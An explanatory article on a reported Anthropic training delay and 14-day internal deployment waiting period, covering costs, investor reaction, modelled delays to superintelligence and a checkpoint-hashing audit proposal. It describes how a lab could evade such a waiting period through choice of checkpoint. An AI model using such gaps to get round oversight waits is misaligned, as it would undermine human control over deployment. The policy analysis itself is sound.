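The company had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train its models and run them for customers. According to Nolan, these moves are indefinite, and more than 100 further employees, including several senior leaders, were moving from the teams that build the models. The transfers may matter more than the six weeks. A training run can start in January and make up some of the lost time, but researchers who have left the pretraining team indefinitely are no longer making the next model more capable.

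How much the delay costs depends on what Anthropic does with the chips. The earlier estimate of $1.5 billion for six weeks could be far too high if the company uses the chips to improve models it has already pretrained. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to use its compute for later stages of training anyway. In that case, the company would be presenting an ordinary gap in its schedule as a sacrifice.

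There are two reasons to doubt this, though neither settles it. METR's evaluators were already inside the company, so they could in principle find out whether a run had been due to start in November. EconoTimes also reported, before the essay appeared, that Anthropic's share prospectus described a delay of more than a month to a new base model, apparently the same one. Investors can sue a company for their losses if its prospectus misleads them, so the statement is more reliable than a blog post. But the prospectus could be truthful even if the delay did the company no harm.

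The prospectus gave only safeguards against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) as the reason for the delay, while Amodei's essay also cited alignment. The difference matters for judging whether the delay was selfless, because theft gives labs a stronger commercial reason to slow down than any other danger they cite. Most of the damage from a misaligned model might fall on strangers, but a thief who copied Claude would take Anthropic's most valuable property.

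Another reader, Roger Dearnaley, thought Anthropic's conduct was rational given its aims. Dearnaley supposed that AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and 60% if anyone else does. On those numbers stopping alone is a bad bet. The same numbers can support a short delay, however. Suppose Anthropic has a 40% chance of getting there first:

| What Anthropic does | Chance that it arrives first | Chance of a good outcome if it does | Overall chance of a good outcome |
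|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 40% | 80% | 68% |
| Drops out | 0% | n/a | 60% |
| Delays six weeks | 38% | 82% | 68.4% |

The last row assumes that the delay lowers Anthropic's chance of arriving first by 2 percentage points and raises the chance that its AI turns out well by 2 points. Both numbers are guesses, but they show how a company that refuses to stop could still have good reason to delay. The argument depends on Anthropic being right that it is safer than its rivals, and leaders at OpenAI or Google could put their own company in the first row.

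### The share price on 30 November

Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement. One morning's price can't show that investors rewarded the company for its caution, which would have helped the case for slowing down.

Investors who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay when they bought the shares. On 30 November they learned that it would last at least six weeks, that it also concerned alignment, and that Anthropic had added a 14-day waiting period and a legislative programme. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, but some buyers may have concluded that the company had a much stronger model than anyone knew. Its joint statement with OpenAI five days later suggests that the rumours had some basis. The shares may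 therefore have risen because investors expected faster progress.

The size of the jump also counts against the simple explanation. For a company worth $1 trillion, 7% is $70 billion, almost fifty times the estimated $1.5 billion cost of the delay. That cost should lower the company's value by only 0.15%, which would be invisible if its shares typically move 4% a day for other reasons. An analyst would need about 2,800 similar announcements to average out the random movements enough to detect it.

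The rise does show that investors didn't panic. If they had thought Anthropic would lose its place among the leading labs because of the six weeks, the loss would have been far larger than 0.15%, and a rise would have required good news that same morning to outweigh it. A chief executive who is afraid to mention safety to shareholders can take some comfort from the lack of panic, but not much from the 7%.

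### Fourteen days, and how to count them

Amodei presented Anthropic's 14-day waiting period as a first step towards the 60-to-90-day wait he wants the law to require. He compared such a wait to the control rods that keep the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

A lab that announces a waiting period can evade it fairly easily. Labs save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the period starts with the first checkpoint, a lab could let 14 days pass before training has finished. If it starts with the last one, the lab could use a nearly finished version during the wait.

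annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposed a way to close these gaps three weeks before Anthropic's announcement:

1. When the lab saves a checkpoint, it sends an outside auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the model from it.
2. For a fixed number of days, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.
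3. The lab may keep training the model during the wait, but each new checkpoint needs its own hash and its own wait.
4. In an emergency the auditor may release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a harmful model that is already causing damage.

The auditor can later compare the models that researchers used with the dates on file. The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. It would not restrict training, because a ban on further training would encourage labs to save fewer checkpoints for testing. The rule's weak point is the word "substantially", since a model's abilities have to be measured before anyone knows whether the wait applies. Anthropic faces the same problem in deciding which of its models advance the frontier.

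### How much slower is this?

The best available estimates of what a waiting period achieves come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress might accelerate. In the model, AI takes over coding first, then deciding which experiments to run. Each improvement speeds up research towards the next, while limited computing power and increasingly hard problems slow it down. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a waiting period to the latest version of this model. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people. They assumed that researchers keep working during each wait with the best model already available to them.

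A 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. Both delays are longer than the wait because the wait applies to every new model, and slower research on one generation makes the next one late too. A wait also sets research back further when progress is faster. A 60-day-old model is two months behind at today's pace, but if AI made research four times as fast, it would be behind by eight months of today's progress.

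Still, the researchers never have to stop, and the model they fall back on is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. That is why Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposal would not gain the extra year or two that he hoped for in September. The table sets their results beside Lifland's estimates, which use slightly different milestones:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
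|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The two sets of estimates agree well, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because they come from the same family of models. Lifland's figures are the middle values of wide ranges. They also assume that the 60-to-90-day rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he considers generous. Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier, and the company calls it an experiment, so it may not last.

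Each day of waiting adds less delay as the wait gets longer. The first 14 days each delay superintelligence by about 2.6 days, and the next 46 by about 1.9 days each. If that second rate held, a lab would need to wait about six months to delay superintelligence by a year. The nine months that the AI Futures Project suggested would delay it by about a year and a half, which is the sort of time Amodei had in mind. These estimates are crude because they extend a straight line through two results. The rate would probably keep falling, so the real waits might have to be longer.

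Anthropic's training delay does less by this measure, although it sounds more dramatic. Lifland suspects that it gains slightly more than the two or three days his group estimated. Researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so the run that starts in January will use better ones. The six weeks would matter much more if capability research stopped too, as in Gan's simulated pauses.

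Counting the days of delay also misses some of what Anthropic wanted from it. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the model much harder to steal, the delay reduces the danger even if superintelligence arrives just as soon. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait will also help the company by giving it practice at this kind of pacing. Engineers may learn which tasks depend on the newest model and how to enforce the rule, before a law or a more frightening model makes a 90-day wait necessary.

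Other critics doubt the strategy itself. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. For people who want recursive self-improvement to stop, a rule that adds two weeks to each round is inadequate because it lets the process continue. Lifland welcomes waiting periods and wants much longer ones, but he would rather limit the compute that labs spend on capability research than wait for a model to cross a threshold that nobody can measure well.

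The estimates also cover the case where all the leading labs wait, but so far only Anthropic has promised to. If it keeps to its 14 days throughout and the model is right, Anthropic will reach superintelligence 37 days later than it otherwise would, but OpenAI will not be delayed. OpenAI was about a week behind in November, so the main effect could be to change which company gets there first.
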